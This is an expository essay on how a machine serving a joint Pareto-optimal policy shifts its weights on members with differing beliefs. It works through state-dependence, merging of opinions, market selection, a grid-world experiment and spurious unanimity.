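Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler showed that a group can have beliefs of its own if the unanimity condition is weakened, and Dietrich showed this in a different way. A group that commissions a Pareto optimal joint policy keeps the full unanimity condition, so it must give up something else.

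### Which condition the group breaks

The group violates *state-independence*, the requirement that an agent rank outcomes the same way in every state of the world. With equal starting weights, the group's current weights on red are 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob, so giving Alice the whole cake scores 27 and giving it to Bob scores 3. On green, the scores are reversed.

Two of Savage's axioms rule this out. One requires preferences between outcomes to stay the same whatever event they are conditional on. The other requires that a person who would rather win one prize on red than on green would also rather win any other prize on red. *Representation and aggregation of preferences under uncertainty* (Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud, 2007) recounts that Christopher Chambers and Takashi Hayashi traced the conflict with the Pareto principle to these two axioms. Alice and Bob's group violates the second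 axiom because it would rather bet on red if the prize goes to Alice and on green if it goes to Bob.

The same failure is more disturbing when seen as a violation of *statewise dominance*, the principle that an act that yields something at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. With starting weights of one half each, before anyone opens the box, the group ranks an even split for certain above giving Alice the whole cake for certain, by 20 to 15, and above giving Bob the whole cake for certain by the same margin. Yet it ranks the bet above the split, by 27 to 20, even though the bet can only end with one of them getting the whole cake, an outcome it ranks below the split. Ceron and Vergopoulos prove that, for the groups they study, statewise dominance and state-independence hold or fail together.

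An individual with preferences like these would seem confused, but to exploit the group, a trader needs it to pay for a trade and then pay to reverse it. The group will pay a small fee to exchange the split for the bet. If the cake turns out to be red, the bet gives Alice the whole cake, which the group now scores at 27, so it won't pay to go back to the split at 20. The same holds for green. A group that used equal weights both before and after opening the box would be easier to exploit. Unless it saw this coming, it would pay for the bet, then pay again to return to the split, and end up where it began, minus two fees.

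The group still satisfies the other parts of the Bayesian model. A weighted sum of expected utilities ranks any two acts, never produces a cycle, and treats mixtures of acts as an expected-utility maximiser would. The group's ranking of two acts also doesn't depend on what happens in states where the acts agree, a condition that Savage called the sure-thing principle.

### One fixed objective for whole histories

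Since the group loses only state-independence, we can describe it as an agent whose utilities depend on the state. Take any probability distribution *q* that rules out no state which a member with positive weight considers possible. Multiplying and dividing by *q*(*s*) changes nothing, so

Σᵢ wᵢ Σₛ pᵢ(s) uᵢ(xₛ) = Σₛ q(s) · Σᵢ [wᵢ pᵢ(s) / q(s)] uᵢ(xₛ)

where xₛ is the outcome that the policy yields in state *s*. The right-hand side is an ordinary expectation under one distribution. The inner sum is a single utility function in which member *i* has the weight wᵢpᵢ(*s*)/*q*(*s*). If a "state" covers the whole course of events, including everything the machine will ever observe, then this function never changes. It assigns a fixed number to every complete history before the machine starts work.

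The shifting weights are still there, but they appear only when we describe the group's aims partway through. After evidence *o*, the group updates *q* by Bayes' rule and maximises the conditional expectation of the same fixed utility function. The terms *q*(*s*) cancel, and this conditional expectation equals

(1/q(o)) · Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢ(o) · Eᵢ[uᵢ | o]

The factor 1/*q*(*o*) is the same for every option, so it doesn't affect the choice. Dropping it leaves the familiar rule, which multiplies each member's starting weight by the likelihood. The weights on what each member expects *given the evidence so far* therefore change, while the weights on complete histories stay as the members fixed them on the first day.

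The group's utility function over complete histories stays the same, but the way it trades off Alice's prospects against Bob's changes over time. The group's attitude to its own future also counts against calling this a change of values. An agent whose goals are about to change usually has a reason to prevent it, because its later self will work against what it wants now. This group has no such reason, because it already wants its later self to use the later weights. Similarly, an insurer who has promised to pay after a fire doesn't come to care more about a customer when the house burns down.

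Critch's coin is a special case of this construction. If *q* is the average of the members' beliefs, weighted by their starting weights, then the weight wᵢpᵢ(*s*)/*q*(*s*) is the posterior probability that the coin chose member *i*, given state *s*. These weights sum to one in every state. The imaginary decision-maker has a fixed utility function too, because she always wants to serve whichever member the coin chose.

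### The price: probabilities that nobody can observe

Nothing in the argument determined *q*. Here are the state-dependent weights for Alice and Bob, with equal starting weights, under three different reference distributions:

| Reference probability of red | Alice's weight on red | Bob's weight on red | Alice's weight on green | Bob's weight on green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
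| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.5 |

In each row the bet is worth 27, the split 20 and always giving Alice the cake 15. The three descriptions agree about every act, so we can't tell from the group's choices which one is right. In the second row, which uses Alice's beliefs as the reference, her weight is constant and only Bob's depends on the colour. In the third row, Bob's weight is constant and only Alice's depends on the colour. Whose weight changes therefore depends partly on which reference beliefs *q* we use. Changing *q* rescales both weights on a given colour by the same factor, so their ratio, which decides who gets the cake, is the same in every row.

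Hence an observer could not discover any belief about the colour from the group's behaviour. If the group seems to care a lot about what happens on green, it may think green is likely, or it may think green is unlikely but attach great importance to it. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *State-dependent utilities*, found the same problem in theories of individual choice. Axioms such as Savage's give a unique probability only once it is decided which outcomes count as constant, meaning equally good in every state, and a different decision can give a different probability.

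Suppose we try to measure the belief of Alice and Bob's group by offering it a small prize on red and the same prize on green, and seeing how it trades one off against the other. The group behaves as if red were 90% likely if the prize is for Alice, 10% likely if it is for Bob, and 50% likely if both get a prize that they value equally. In each case, we assume that the prize is worth as much to the group on red as on green, and nothing about the group makes that assumption more justified for one prize than for another.

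State-dependent utility can be reasonable for an individual. Money may be worth less to someone who is too ill to spend it, and an umbrella is worth more in the rain. In those cases, the person's health or the weather explains why the utility changes. But neither Alice nor Bob cares about the colour of the cake, and the group's utilities depend on it only because the two disagree about how likely each colour is. Mongin considered state-dependence as a way out of the impossibility but, as Gajdos and colleagues report, argued against it. He showed that letting utilities depend on the state no longer helps once beliefs are pinned down.

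How much this matters depends on what the group is for. People who commission a joint policy want a set of instructions, which they can write without settling on a group probability. Their own beliefs remain as observable as before, because each of them can still bet alone. But a panel of engineers that has to tell the public how likely a dam is to fail needs a group probability, and a rule that gives 90% or 10% depending on who would receive a prize is useless to them. Critch's problem is about a joint policy, so the lack of a group belief seems tolerable there. It would become a problem if outsiders wanted to audit the machine by comparing the probabilities it reports with its actions.

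### Does the group discover which values are correct?

Critch suggests that a shift of weights might feel like finding a moral answer. This idea treats the coin as a real hidden fact that determines both how the world works and which utility function is the *correct* one to pursue. The starting weights become prior beliefs about that fact. He admits that many people would call this a type error, but notes that many also feel that observing the world can settle moral questions.

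Treating these changes in weight as learning about morality has serious problems. The evidence that moves the weights needn't have anything to do with morality. A red cake would count as showing that Alice's values were correct, but if she and Bob had swapped beliefs about the colour, it would have counted as showing that his were. And if two members make all the same predictions but disagree completely about right and wrong, no observation will ever shift their weights, so the agent would learn nothing about the only question on which they differ.

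The supposed beliefs about morality also depend on an arbitrary choice of units. If we multiply Bob's utilities by ten and divide his weight by ten, the weights become 0.5 and 0.05, which rescale to about 91% for Alice and 9% for Bob. On the proposed reading, the agent has gone from being undecided between two moral outlooks to being fairly sure of one, even though all its choices are the same. We could call the weights degrees of belief in a moral view only if we had already settled how to compare Alice's utilities with Bob's.

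The psychological suggestion is harder to dismiss. Values and factual beliefs often go together. A civil servant might be torn between two schools of economic thought, each with its own forecasts and its own view of a good society. If one school's forecasts fail year after year, she may well lose faith in its ideals as well as its models. To her, that could feel like learning something about what matters. Losing faith in the ideals would be reasonable if she had grounds to think that people who forecast well also tend to judge well about values. In that case the hidden fact would be a real hypothesis of hers, and her starting weights would be genuine beliefs. Alice and Bob have no such hypothesis. Their weights come from a bargain, and the theorem would apply in the same way if both were certain that there are no moral facts.

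If people's minds worked like Critch's mixture, we would expect their moral convictions to shift after factual surprises that have no bearing on those convictions, and to stay the same when the competing outlooks had made the same predictions. Psychologists could look for both patterns.

### What if the model of rationality is too strict?

Subjective expected utility is a demanding standard. A looser one might allow a group to have beliefs of its own, and economists have tried several ways of loosening it.

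Ceron and Vergopoulos weaken both sides of the conflict at once. They require the group to prefer an act only if every member finds it at least as good *and* it is at least as good in every state by the group's own ranking of outcomes. Along with some more technical conditions, this leads to the rule

V₀(f) = γ · Σᵢ αᵢ Eᵢ[uᵢ(f)] + (1 − γ) · E₀[u₀(f)]

The first part is ex ante aggregation, and the second is the expected utility of a planner with beliefs p₀ and utility function u₀. The first part has weight γ, a number between zero and one, and the second has weight 1 − γ. With equal weights for Alice and Bob, the bet scores 27 on the first part and 15 on the second, while the split scores 20 on both. The group therefore bets if 27γ + 15(1 − γ) is more than 20, that is, if γ is above 5/12.

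They also give an example in which unanimity favours caution. A father can pay for three years of university for each of his two children, or for eight years for whichever does better in a test. Each child thinks their chance of doing better is only one in three, and so expects 8/3 years from the test, which is less than three. Both children therefore prefer the shorter degrees, although the test would give them eight years in total instead of six. Here the rule follows the children's preference if γ is above 3/4.

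The compromise doesn't turn the group into a Bayesian agent. Unless the members with positive weight share a prior, the rule satisfies statewise dominance only when γ is zero, and then the members' own evaluations no longer count. The conditions also don't determine how to choose γ, or require the planner's beliefs to be related to the members'. Ceron and Vergopoulos observe that the formula treats the planner as one more member, with weight 1 − γ. If so, the planner's weight will also change with the evidence, depending on how well p₀ predicted it, and the rule will still have the shifting weights that made the group look unlike a single agent.

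Another approach is to drop the assumption that everyone has precise probabilities. People who are unsure of the odds may consider a range of probabilities and judge each option by its worst case within that range. Gajdos and colleagues studied a broad family of preferences that includes these. They found that if the group's preferences also belong to this family, any member who isn't *neutral* towards uncertainty either dictates the group's preferences or has no influence on them. A member is neutral if, whenever they are indifferent between two acts, they are also indifferent between either act and a mixture of the two.

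Surprisingly, shared beliefs do not help in this setting. Suppose Alice and Bob both have no idea what colour the cake is, consider every probability possible, and look only at the worst case. Each values the bet at zero, because each might lose. With weights of one half, unanimity forces the group to value it at zero too. But the group values giving the whole cake to either of them at 15, and the bet is certain to end in one of these two ways. If the group also judged by the worst case, it would have to value the bet at 15. Uncertainty about who will get the cake matters to Alice and Bob, but not to a group that weighs them equally. Gajdos and colleagues use an example with the same structure, and construct a similar failure for a different model of caution in which both members give an event a probability of exactly one half.

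Letting the group violate a weak form of the sure-thing principle can restore the weighted sum, but the group then has no complete ranking of options conditional on an event. For a joint policy, that would be worse than losing state-independence. The rule for updating weights relies on splitting the weighted sum into one part for each observation, which isn't possible when members judge the whole policy by its worst case.

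A third possibility is to let agents leave some options unranked. In Truman Bewley's model, an agent considers a range of probabilities and prefers one act to another only if it does at least as well under all of them. Eric Danan and colleagues showed in 2016 that a group of this kind can give every member weight if their ranges overlap. If Alice thinks the probability of red is between 60% and 95%, and Bob thinks it is between 5% and 65%, the group can use the range from 60% to 65%. This works because Alice and Bob no longer both prefer the bet to the split. The bet is worth anything from 18 to 28.5 to Alice, so she can't rank it against a split worth 20, and Bob can't either.

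Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, shows that this escape works in fewer cases than it seems to. He allows members to find some probabilities more plausible than others. Each probability *p* carries a penalty cᵢ(*p*), which is zero if member *i* finds *p* most plausible and grows as *p* becomes less plausible. A member prefers act *f* to act *g* if, for every *p*, the expected utility of *f* plus the penalty is at least the expected utility of *g*, so objections based on far-fetched probabilities count for less. Nakamura proves that the group's penalty must satisfy c₀(*p*) ≥ αᵢcᵢ(*p*) for every member *i* and every *p*, where αᵢ is the member's weight. The group's penalty is zero at any probability it finds most plausible, so every member with positive weight must also find that probability most plausible.

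So if Alice's most plausible value for red is 62% and Bob's is 63%, one of them gets no weight, however much the rest of their opinions overlap. Members who regard all the values in an interval as equally plausible have a better chance of both getting weight, since their intervals may share a value. Nakamura's agents may even violate transitivity, so his result holds for groups that are far from the Bayesian ideal.

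The condition he finds also appears in the theory of trade. Luca Rigotti, Chris Shannon and Tomasz Strzalecki had shown in 2008 that traders with closely related preferences, who face no uncertainty about the total available to them, must share a most plausible belief to reach a Pareto optimal allocation without betting.

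## How fast do the weights move, and where do they end up?

Opening the box settles Alice and Bob's bet at once, because the colour of the cake is all there is to learn. A joint policy that runs for years may respond to thousands of observations, most of which shift the weights only slightly. These small shifts can add up until one member has almost all the weight, or they can shrink until the weights barely change.

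Suppose the machine tosses the same coin every day. Alice is certain it lands heads 70% of the time, Bob is certain it is fair, and they start with equal weights. Each head multiplies the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by 0.7 ÷ 0.5 = 1.4, and each tail multiplies it by 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. After seven heads and three tails, in any order, the ratio is 1.4⁷ × 0.6³, or about 2.28, so Alice's weight is 0.69 and Bob's is 0.31. After seventy heads and thirty tails, the ratio is about 3,700 to 1.

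Seven heads in ten flips is weak evidence, since a fair coin gives at least seven heads about one time in six. But Alice's weight is now above 2/3, so if the machine divides a cake on the same terms as before, she gets all of it.

### Drift and luck

The logarithm of the ratio is easier to follow, because each observation then adds a number to it:

ln(Alice's current weight ÷ Bob's) = ln(w₁ ÷ w₂) + Σₜ ln(P₁(oₜ) ÷ P₂(oₜ))

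Here Pᵢ(oₜ) is the probability that member *i* assigns to observation *t* after seeing the earlier ones. A head adds 0.34 to the log ratio and a tail subtracts 0.51. The starting weights enter the log ratio only once, but the sum can keep growing as long as the machine runs.

How fast it grows depends on how far each member's beliefs are from the truth. The usual measure of this distance is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. If *p*(*x*) is the true probability of an observation *x*, and *q*(*x*) is the probability that someone gives it, the divergence of *q* from the truth is

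D(p ‖ q) = Σₓ p(x) · ln(p(x) ÷ q(x))

The divergence is zero if *q* is correct and positive otherwise. It is large if *q* gives low probabilities to things that happen often. When the observations are independent draws from *p*, the log ratio changes on average by

D(p ‖ p₂) − D(p ‖ p₁)

per observation, where p₁ and p₂ are Alice's and Bob's probabilities. If the coin really does land heads 70% of the time, Alice's divergence is zero and Bob's is 0.082, so the log ratio rises by an average of 0.082 per toss. If the coin is fair, it falls by 0.087 per toss. Each member therefore expects the weights to drift their way.

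If both members' beliefs are wrong, the weights drift towards the member with the smaller divergence. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time is ten percentage points from both beliefs, but Bob's divergence is 0.020 and Alice's is 0.023, so the weights slowly shift towards Bob. The two divergences are equal when the coin lands heads 60.3% of the time.

Where a member's weight ends up therefore depends on who else is in the group. QuantEcon's online lecture *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets* gives an example in which one agent's belief has a divergence of 0.108 from the truth. This agent ends up with everything if the other agent's divergence is 0.241, but with nothing if it is 0.082.

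Luck matters more than drift at first, because drift grows in proportion to the number of tosses, while the typical size of the random swings grows only with the square root of that number. If Alice is right about the coin, Bob still has a 35% chance of having the larger weight after ten tosses, and about a 2% chance after a hundred.

As beliefs get closer, the drift shrinks roughly with the square of the gap between them. If Alice says 51% heads instead of 70%, and she is right, the average drift takes about 3,500 tosses to reach odds of two to one. With the original beliefs, it takes about eight. Bob could start with nine times Alice's weight and lose that lead in about 27 tosses of a 70% coin. So if two members disagree strongly and permanently about something the machine observes every day, the starting weights they negotiate matter mostly for the first few weeks.

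If the two divergences are exactly equal, the log ratio of the weights has no drift, but it still wanders, with wider and wider swings. Neither agent dominates permanently, but over time it becomes likely that, at any given moment, one of them has nearly all the weight. When QuantEcon simulated such a tie, one agent or the other had more than 95% of the total weight in 43% of the runs at step 10 and in 96% at step 2,000.

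### When the members can learn

Alice and Bob have so far learned nothing from the coin, because each was certain of a single figure. Suppose instead that both know the coin is either fair or a 70% coin. Alice is 90% sure that it is the 70% coin, and Bob is 90% sure that it is fair. Let *L* be the probability of the tosses so far on a 70% coin, divided by their probability on a fair one. The ratio of the weights is now

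(0.9L + 0.1) ÷ (0.1L + 0.9)

This can never exceed 9 or fall below 1/9, however long the machine goes on tossing.

| Alice's current weight | Start | 7 heads in 10 | 70 heads in 100 | Long run, 70% coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each is certain of one figure | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.9997 | 1 |
| Each is 90% sure of one figure | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The weights in the bottom row end up the same as the weights for the red cake. Alice and Bob learn which coin they have gradually, by tossing it, whereas they learn the colour of the cake at once, by opening the box. Once they know which coin they have, they no longer disagree about anything they could bet on.

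After seventy heads in a hundred tosses, Alice and Bob are both more than 99.7% sure that they have the 70% coin, so they agree about nearly everything the coin will do next. Alice keeps nine times Bob's weight. From then on, the machine maximises a weighted sum with shared beliefs and fixed weights, as in Harsanyi's theorem, but these aren't the weights they started with. Someone who knew only their current beliefs couldn't work out how the machine should treat them. Beker and Espino (2007) make the same point about economies of Bayesian agents with different priors, where Pareto optimal allocations typically depend on history.

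If a member gives another member's whole view of the world some chance of being right, the first member's weight relative to the other's can fall only by a limited factor. For example, if Bob gives Alice's view at least a one in ten chance of being right, he gives every possible series of observations at least a tenth of the probability that she gives it. No evidence can then multiply her weight relative to his by more than ten.

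### Why agreement and settled weights go together

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published the general theorem in 1962. It concerns beliefs about the entire future, including events such as "in the long run, 70% of the tosses are heads". Two members' beliefs are *mutually absolutely continuous* if the members assign probability zero to exactly the same events. In that case, each member can be certain that their forecasts will merge, meaning that the largest gap between their probabilities for any future event shrinks to zero over time.

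QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* gives a proof that runs through the likelihood ratio, which is also what moves the weights. Let Zₙ be the probability that Alice gave to the first *n* observations, divided by the probability that Bob gave to them. Bob does not expect this ratio to change on average. With the original coin, for example, he expects the next toss to multiply it by 0.5 × 1.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1. A ratio with this property, which can never be negative, must eventually settle down. If the two beliefs are mutually absolutely continuous, it settles at a limit Z∞ that is neither zero nor infinite. The largest gap between the members' forecasts after *n* observations is then

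dₙ = E₂[ |Z∞ − Zₙ| given the first n observations ] ÷ 2Zₙ

The gap is half the proportional change, up or down, that Bob still expects in the ratio. As that expected change shrinks toward zero, so does the disagreement about the future.

The limiting weights can still be very unequal. In QuantEcon's running example, two agents at first expect 11% and 89% heads but consider every bias possible. Both watch a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. The theorem doesn't quite cover this case, because both agents give probability zero to a bias of exactly 65%, but their forecasts merge anyway. The ratio of the first agent's weight to the second's approaches the ratio of how plausible each originally found a bias of 65%, which is (0.35 ÷ 0.65)⁷, or about 1 to 76. The first agent therefore ends up with little over 1% of the weight because its initial forecast was further from 65%, even though both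 agents come to make the same forecasts.

Two members' beliefs are *mutually singular* if each member is certain of something the other considers impossible. The original Alice was certain that the share of heads would settle at 70%, and the original Bob that it would settle at 50%. If either is right, the other's weight approaches zero but doesn't reach it after any finite number of tosses, because both thought every finite sequence possible.

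For a case in between, suppose Alice is sure that the coin favours tails and considers every bias in that direction equally likely, while Bob considers every bias in either direction equally likely. If the coin does favour tails, the ratio of their weights settles at two to one in Alice's favour, because Bob put half of his probability on biases towards heads. If it favours heads, Alice's weight goes to zero, because she had ruled that out.

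The weights can keep moving even when the agents almost agree about the next observation. Suppose Alice is certain of 70% and right, and Bob again considers every bias equally likely. After seventy heads in a hundred tosses, Bob gives the next toss a 69.6% chance of landing heads, almost the same as Alice. But her weight is already about 9 times his, and it will be about 28 times his after a thousand typical tosses and 87 times after ten thousand. Because Bob has to learn the bias from the tosses, he keeps losing a little weight relative to Alice on average, and the ratio grows without limit. He still keeps far more weight than when he was certain that the coin was fair, where her weight was 3,700 times his after only a hundred tosses.

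For independent observations, a theorem that Shizuo Kakutani proved in 1948 gives how quickly disagreement must shrink for the weights to settle. Suppose two members predict a series of noisy measurements, using bell-shaped distributions of the same width. If the gap between their predictions for measurement *m* is proportional to 1/*m*, the divergence is proportional to 1/*m*², which has a finite sum, so the weights settle. If the gap is proportional to 1/√*m*, the divergence is proportional to 1/*m*, which has an infinite sum. In that case, if one member is right, the other's weight goes to zero, even though their predictions for the next measurement become indistinguishable.

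### From weights to shares

A weight of 0.69 does not entitle Alice to 69% of anything. What she gets depends on the members' utilities. Suppose the machine can cut a cake anywhere. At the best division, moving a crumb from Bob to Alice can't raise the weighted sum, and neither can moving one back, so

w₁P₁(o) · u₁′(c₁) = w₂P₂(o) · u₂′(c₂)

where cᵢ is member *i*'s share and uᵢ′(cᵢ) is their marginal utility, the extra utility per extra bit of cake. This is the older rule from the theory of risk-sharing. Karl Borch developed the condition in 1962 for insurers who insure one another. In 1968 Robert Wilson extended it to *syndicates*, groups that share the proceeds of a risky venture, and he allowed their members to have different beliefs.

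With logarithmic utility, marginal utility is 1/*c*, so shares equal current weights. More generally, utility with *constant relative risk aversion* has marginal utility *c* to the power −γ, where γ measures how much a person dislikes gambling with a given fraction of what they have. Logarithmic utility is the case where γ = 1. If both members have the same γ, the ratio of their shares is the ratio of their weights raised to the power 1/γ. When γ = 2, the nine-to-one ratio of weights after a red cake gives a three-to-one ratio of shares, and Alice gets 75%.

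| Relative risk aversion γ | Alice's share of a red cake | Bob's share after 70 heads in 100 tosses, if each was certain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 90% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 75% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 61% | 16% |

Cautious members therefore bet less on the same disagreement. When γ = 2, we can measure utility by −1/*c*, so an even split is worth −2. If the machine divided the cake 75 to 25 in favour of whoever was right about the colour, each would expect 0.9 × (−1 ÷ 0.75) + 0.1 × (−1 ÷ 0.25) = −1.6, which is better. If it divided the cake 90 to 10, each would expect 0.9 × (−1 ÷ 0.9) + 0.1 × (−1 ÷ 0.1) = −2, the same as with an even split.

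If Alice is right, Bob's share goes to zero along with his weight, but at a fifth of the exponential rate. So the 16% he still gets in the last row, where his weight is below 0.03%, does not protect him permanently.

### Market selection

People can reach such divisions by trading, without anyone choosing weights. Economists call a market *complete* if traders can buy and sell claims on every possible course of events. One such claim might entitle its holder to a cake only if the next three tosses are heads. Under standard assumptions, trade in a complete market leads to a Pareto optimal allocation, so some set of starting weights describes the result. These weights depend on the market value of each trader's possessions.

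In QuantEcon's version, with logarithmic utility and a constant total supply, each trader's share of total wealth always equals their current weight. The price of a claim that pays if an event happens tomorrow is proportional to the average of the traders' probabilities for that event, weighted by their wealth. Critch's imaginary decision-maker would give the event this same average probability, so one can infer her beliefs from prices in such a market.

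Armen Alchian in 1950 and Milton Friedman in 1953 conjectured that markets move wealth towards people with realistic beliefs, until prices reflect those beliefs. Alvaro Sandroni proved a version of this for complete markets in 2000. As Coury and a co-author summarise his result, traders with equal discount factors survive only if their beliefs merge with the truth. A trader survives if their consumption doesn't dwindle to nothing.

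Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result from complete markets to Pareto optimal allocations in general. They found that whether someone survives depends entirely on their beliefs and discount factor. Risk aversion affects how long the process takes, but not who survives. Other things being equal, Bayesians whose prior allowed for the truth are among the survivors, and survival among Bayesians depends on how many parameters they had to learn. Bob's slow loss to an Alice who knew the coin's bias from the start is an example. Because the result concerns Pareto optimality rather than trade, it also covers a machine that hands out cakes indefinitely under a joint policy.

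In these models people value a cake next period at δ times a cake today, where δ is their *discount factor*. A patient member has a higher δ and willingly gives up some cake now for more later. If members discount differently, each one's long-run prospects depend on a survival index,

ln δᵢ − D(p ‖ pᵢ)

and the member with the highest index ends up with everything. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time and the machine tosses it once per period, Alice has the better beliefs, but she still loses in the long run if her discount factor is less than about 0.92 times Bob's. QuantEcon simulated a similar case in which the threshold was 0.81. The agent with better beliefs took over with a discount factor of 0.95 or 0.85 against an opponent's 0.99, and lost everything with 0.75. This is no misfortune from the impatient member's point of view, because she has sold her later cakes for earlier ones.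 But it means that we can't infer from who has the most at the end that this member predicted best.

Even when agents are equally patient, wealth moves to the one whose beliefs have the smallest divergence from the truth. If nobody's beliefs are correct, prices come to reflect that agent's mistakes. In a later paper on asset prices, Blume and Easley also showed that the conditions earlier work had found necessary for survival are not sufficient.

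### Where selection fails

The result depends on traders being able to bet on every disagreement. If no claim pays out on heads, Alice and Bob cannot trade on their views about the coin, so neither gets richer by being right about it. Blume and Easley found that the selection result can fail in incomplete markets, where survival may depend on people's utility functions as well as on their beliefs and patience. In the incomplete markets that Coury and a co-author studied, a range of beliefs survives whatever the traders' discount factors, and at least some of these beliefs never merge with the truth.

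A joint policy is closer to a complete market, because the members can make its instructions depend on anything the machine observes. They lose this advantage if they limit what the instructions may depend on, for example by agreeing that the machine must ignore the coin. This limit protects whoever turns out to be wrong, but it also rules out bets that both members may have expected to gain from.

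Selection can also fail in complete markets if people's preferences have a different form. In the utilities used so far, a single number, γ, measures both how much someone dislikes gambling and how much they dislike having a lot in one year and little in the next. Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin developed *recursive preferences*, which separate the two. Borovička (2020), in *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, analysed an economy with two types of agent who have such preferences and disagree about how fast the economy grows. For broad ranges of plausible parameter values, agents with less accurate beliefs survived alongside the others or took over.

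QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences* explains how this can happen. An agent who is too optimistic about growth buys more of the risky asset and earns its higher average return. She may also save more because she expects high returns. But her riskier portfolio fluctuates more, which slows the long-run growth of her wealth. With ordinary expected utility, the more accurate agent always prevails in the long run. Recursive preferences separate aversion to risk from aversion to uneven consumption over time. An optimist who has become poor may then gain wealth faster than the agent who owns nearly everything, so her share recovers. Both types can survive only if they are more averse to risk than to uneven consumption.

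In Borovička's model, a member's weight is the product of the usual likelihood and a discount factor that depends on that member's own prospects. The likelihood still favours the more accurate member, but the discount factor can outweigh it. This doesn't contradict Critch's theorem, which assumes that members maximise expected utility, but it makes the theorem's long-run consequences less certain for real people, whose attitudes to risk and time may not fit that assumption.

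A different exception arises when people learn from one another. Selection implies that prices eventually reflect only the beliefs of the most accurate trader. In the markets described in *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies*, traders naively adjust their beliefs towards prices, and prices are more accurate than the best trader. Members who revised their beliefs after looking at the current weights might similarly predict better than any of them would alone.

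### The frozen-lake experiment

In an early demonstration of utility weights shifting in a machine, Desai and colleagues adapted FrozenLake, a small grid world from OpenAI's Gym software in which a robot can move in four directions and may slip to a neighbouring square. The robot always knows where it is, so it only has to infer which member's model of the world is right. Desai and colleagues calculated its policy in advance with a standard planning method, using a set of 331 possible divisions of weight between the two members.

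The drift formula explains why the weights moved so quickly between the optimist, who was certain that moves never fail, and the sceptic, who thought that one in five does. In a world without failures, the sceptic's divergence is −ln 0.8, or 0.22 per move, nearly three times the drift of the 70% coin. In a world where one move in five fails, the optimist's divergence is infinite, so a single failure ended the optimist's influence in the second run. If the optimist had allowed a 1% chance of failure, the first failure would have divided the optimist's relative weight by twenty, and it could have partly recovered if few failures followed.

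Desai and colleagues also estimated how much reward the losing member would expect as each run progressed, since a member who expects little from the robot may be tempted to withdraw. At each step of both runs, they simulated 100 continuations under the losing member's beliefs about the world and averaged that member's reward. In the run without failures, the sceptic's expectations stayed high until frame 9, when the robot turned towards the optimist's goal, and then fell sharply. In the run with the early slip, the optimist's expectations collapsed immediately.

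The sceptic is probably calm because, by their own beliefs, there is a 67% chance of at least one slip in the next five moves, and a slip would transfer all the weight to them. A member's weight relative to the other's can therefore fall to a sixth of its former size while that member still expects to win. If this is typical, losing members may not object until the machine visibly changes course, by which time they have already lost most of their influence.

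The 2018 experiment shows little more than that the method runs as intended. It had two runs on one small grid, with beliefs written in by hand. The conference referees who reviewed Desai and colleagues' paper asked for more experiments and for settings in which the robot can't see everything. One also objected to the term "reinforcement learning", since the robot was given both members' models in advance and learned nothing by trial and error. There seems to be no published follow-up with larger problems or real people's beliefs, though one under another name would be easy to miss. Neither member could learn, so the experiment also didn't test the case in which opinions merge and the weights settle.

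## Should unanimity count when it rests on conflicting beliefs?

The rule for shifting weights depends on the ex ante Pareto principle, which rules out an even split because Alice and Bob both prefer the bet. But they both prefer it only because they disagree about the colour, and red can't be both 90% and 10% likely. Several economists have argued that a group has no reason to act on this kind of agreement.

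### Agreement for opposite reasons

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, describe two gentlemen who have agreed to fight a duel, though either can still back out. Each values winning at 1, calling off the duel at 0, and losing, which is fatal, at −5. With these utilities, a man wants to fight only if he puts his chance of winning above 5/6, or about 83%. Each puts his own chance at 85% or more, so both want to fight. But one of them will die, and whoever it is, their utilities will add up to −4, compared with 0 if they call off the duel. Gilboa and colleagues claim only that society can't justify the duel by pointing out that both men want it, which leaves open whether it should go ahead.

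*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) defines *spurious unanimity* as agreement on an act that exists only because conflicting beliefs and conflicting tastes offset each other. In Mongin's example, the people of a poor country with old traditions must decide whether they want a bridge to a rich, fast-growing neighbour. Some want the old way of life to disappear and expect the bridge to bring in a great many foreign goods and people. Others treasure the old ways and expect only a little extra convenience, because they think their country is too small to interest the neighbour's businesses. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin argues that an international organisation willing to pay for it should not base its case on their agreement.

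Even a small disagreement can produce cases like this. Suppose Alice thinks red is 60% likely, Bob thinks it is 55% likely, and both think a separate spinner has an 87% chance of landing on white. Alice then thinks "red and white" is about 52% likely, and Bob thinks it is about 48% likely. If one of them must get the whole cake, both would rather give it to Alice on "red and white" and to Bob otherwise than the other way round. Mongin showed that Savage's axioms guarantee such cases whenever two people want opposite things and their beliefs differ at all.

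His argument concerns an observer who has to judge on the members' behalf, such as a government or a mediator. The observer needs reasons for a judgement, and a preference alone isn't a reason. The observer could adopt the members' own reasons, but if those conflict, the observer can't adopt them all or use the Pareto principle to choose between them. So the members' agreement doesn't commit the observer to either building the bridge or opposing it.

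Mongin extended this argument to cases without uncertainty, where it seems to prove too much. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will both end the old way of life and make people more comfortable. One group welcomes the first effect and regrets the second, the other feels the reverse, and both think the bridge is worth having on balance. Mongin would not defer to them here either. But opposite reasons cast no doubt on the sale of a loaf of bread, where the baker is glad of the money and sorry to lose the bread, and the customer feels the opposite.

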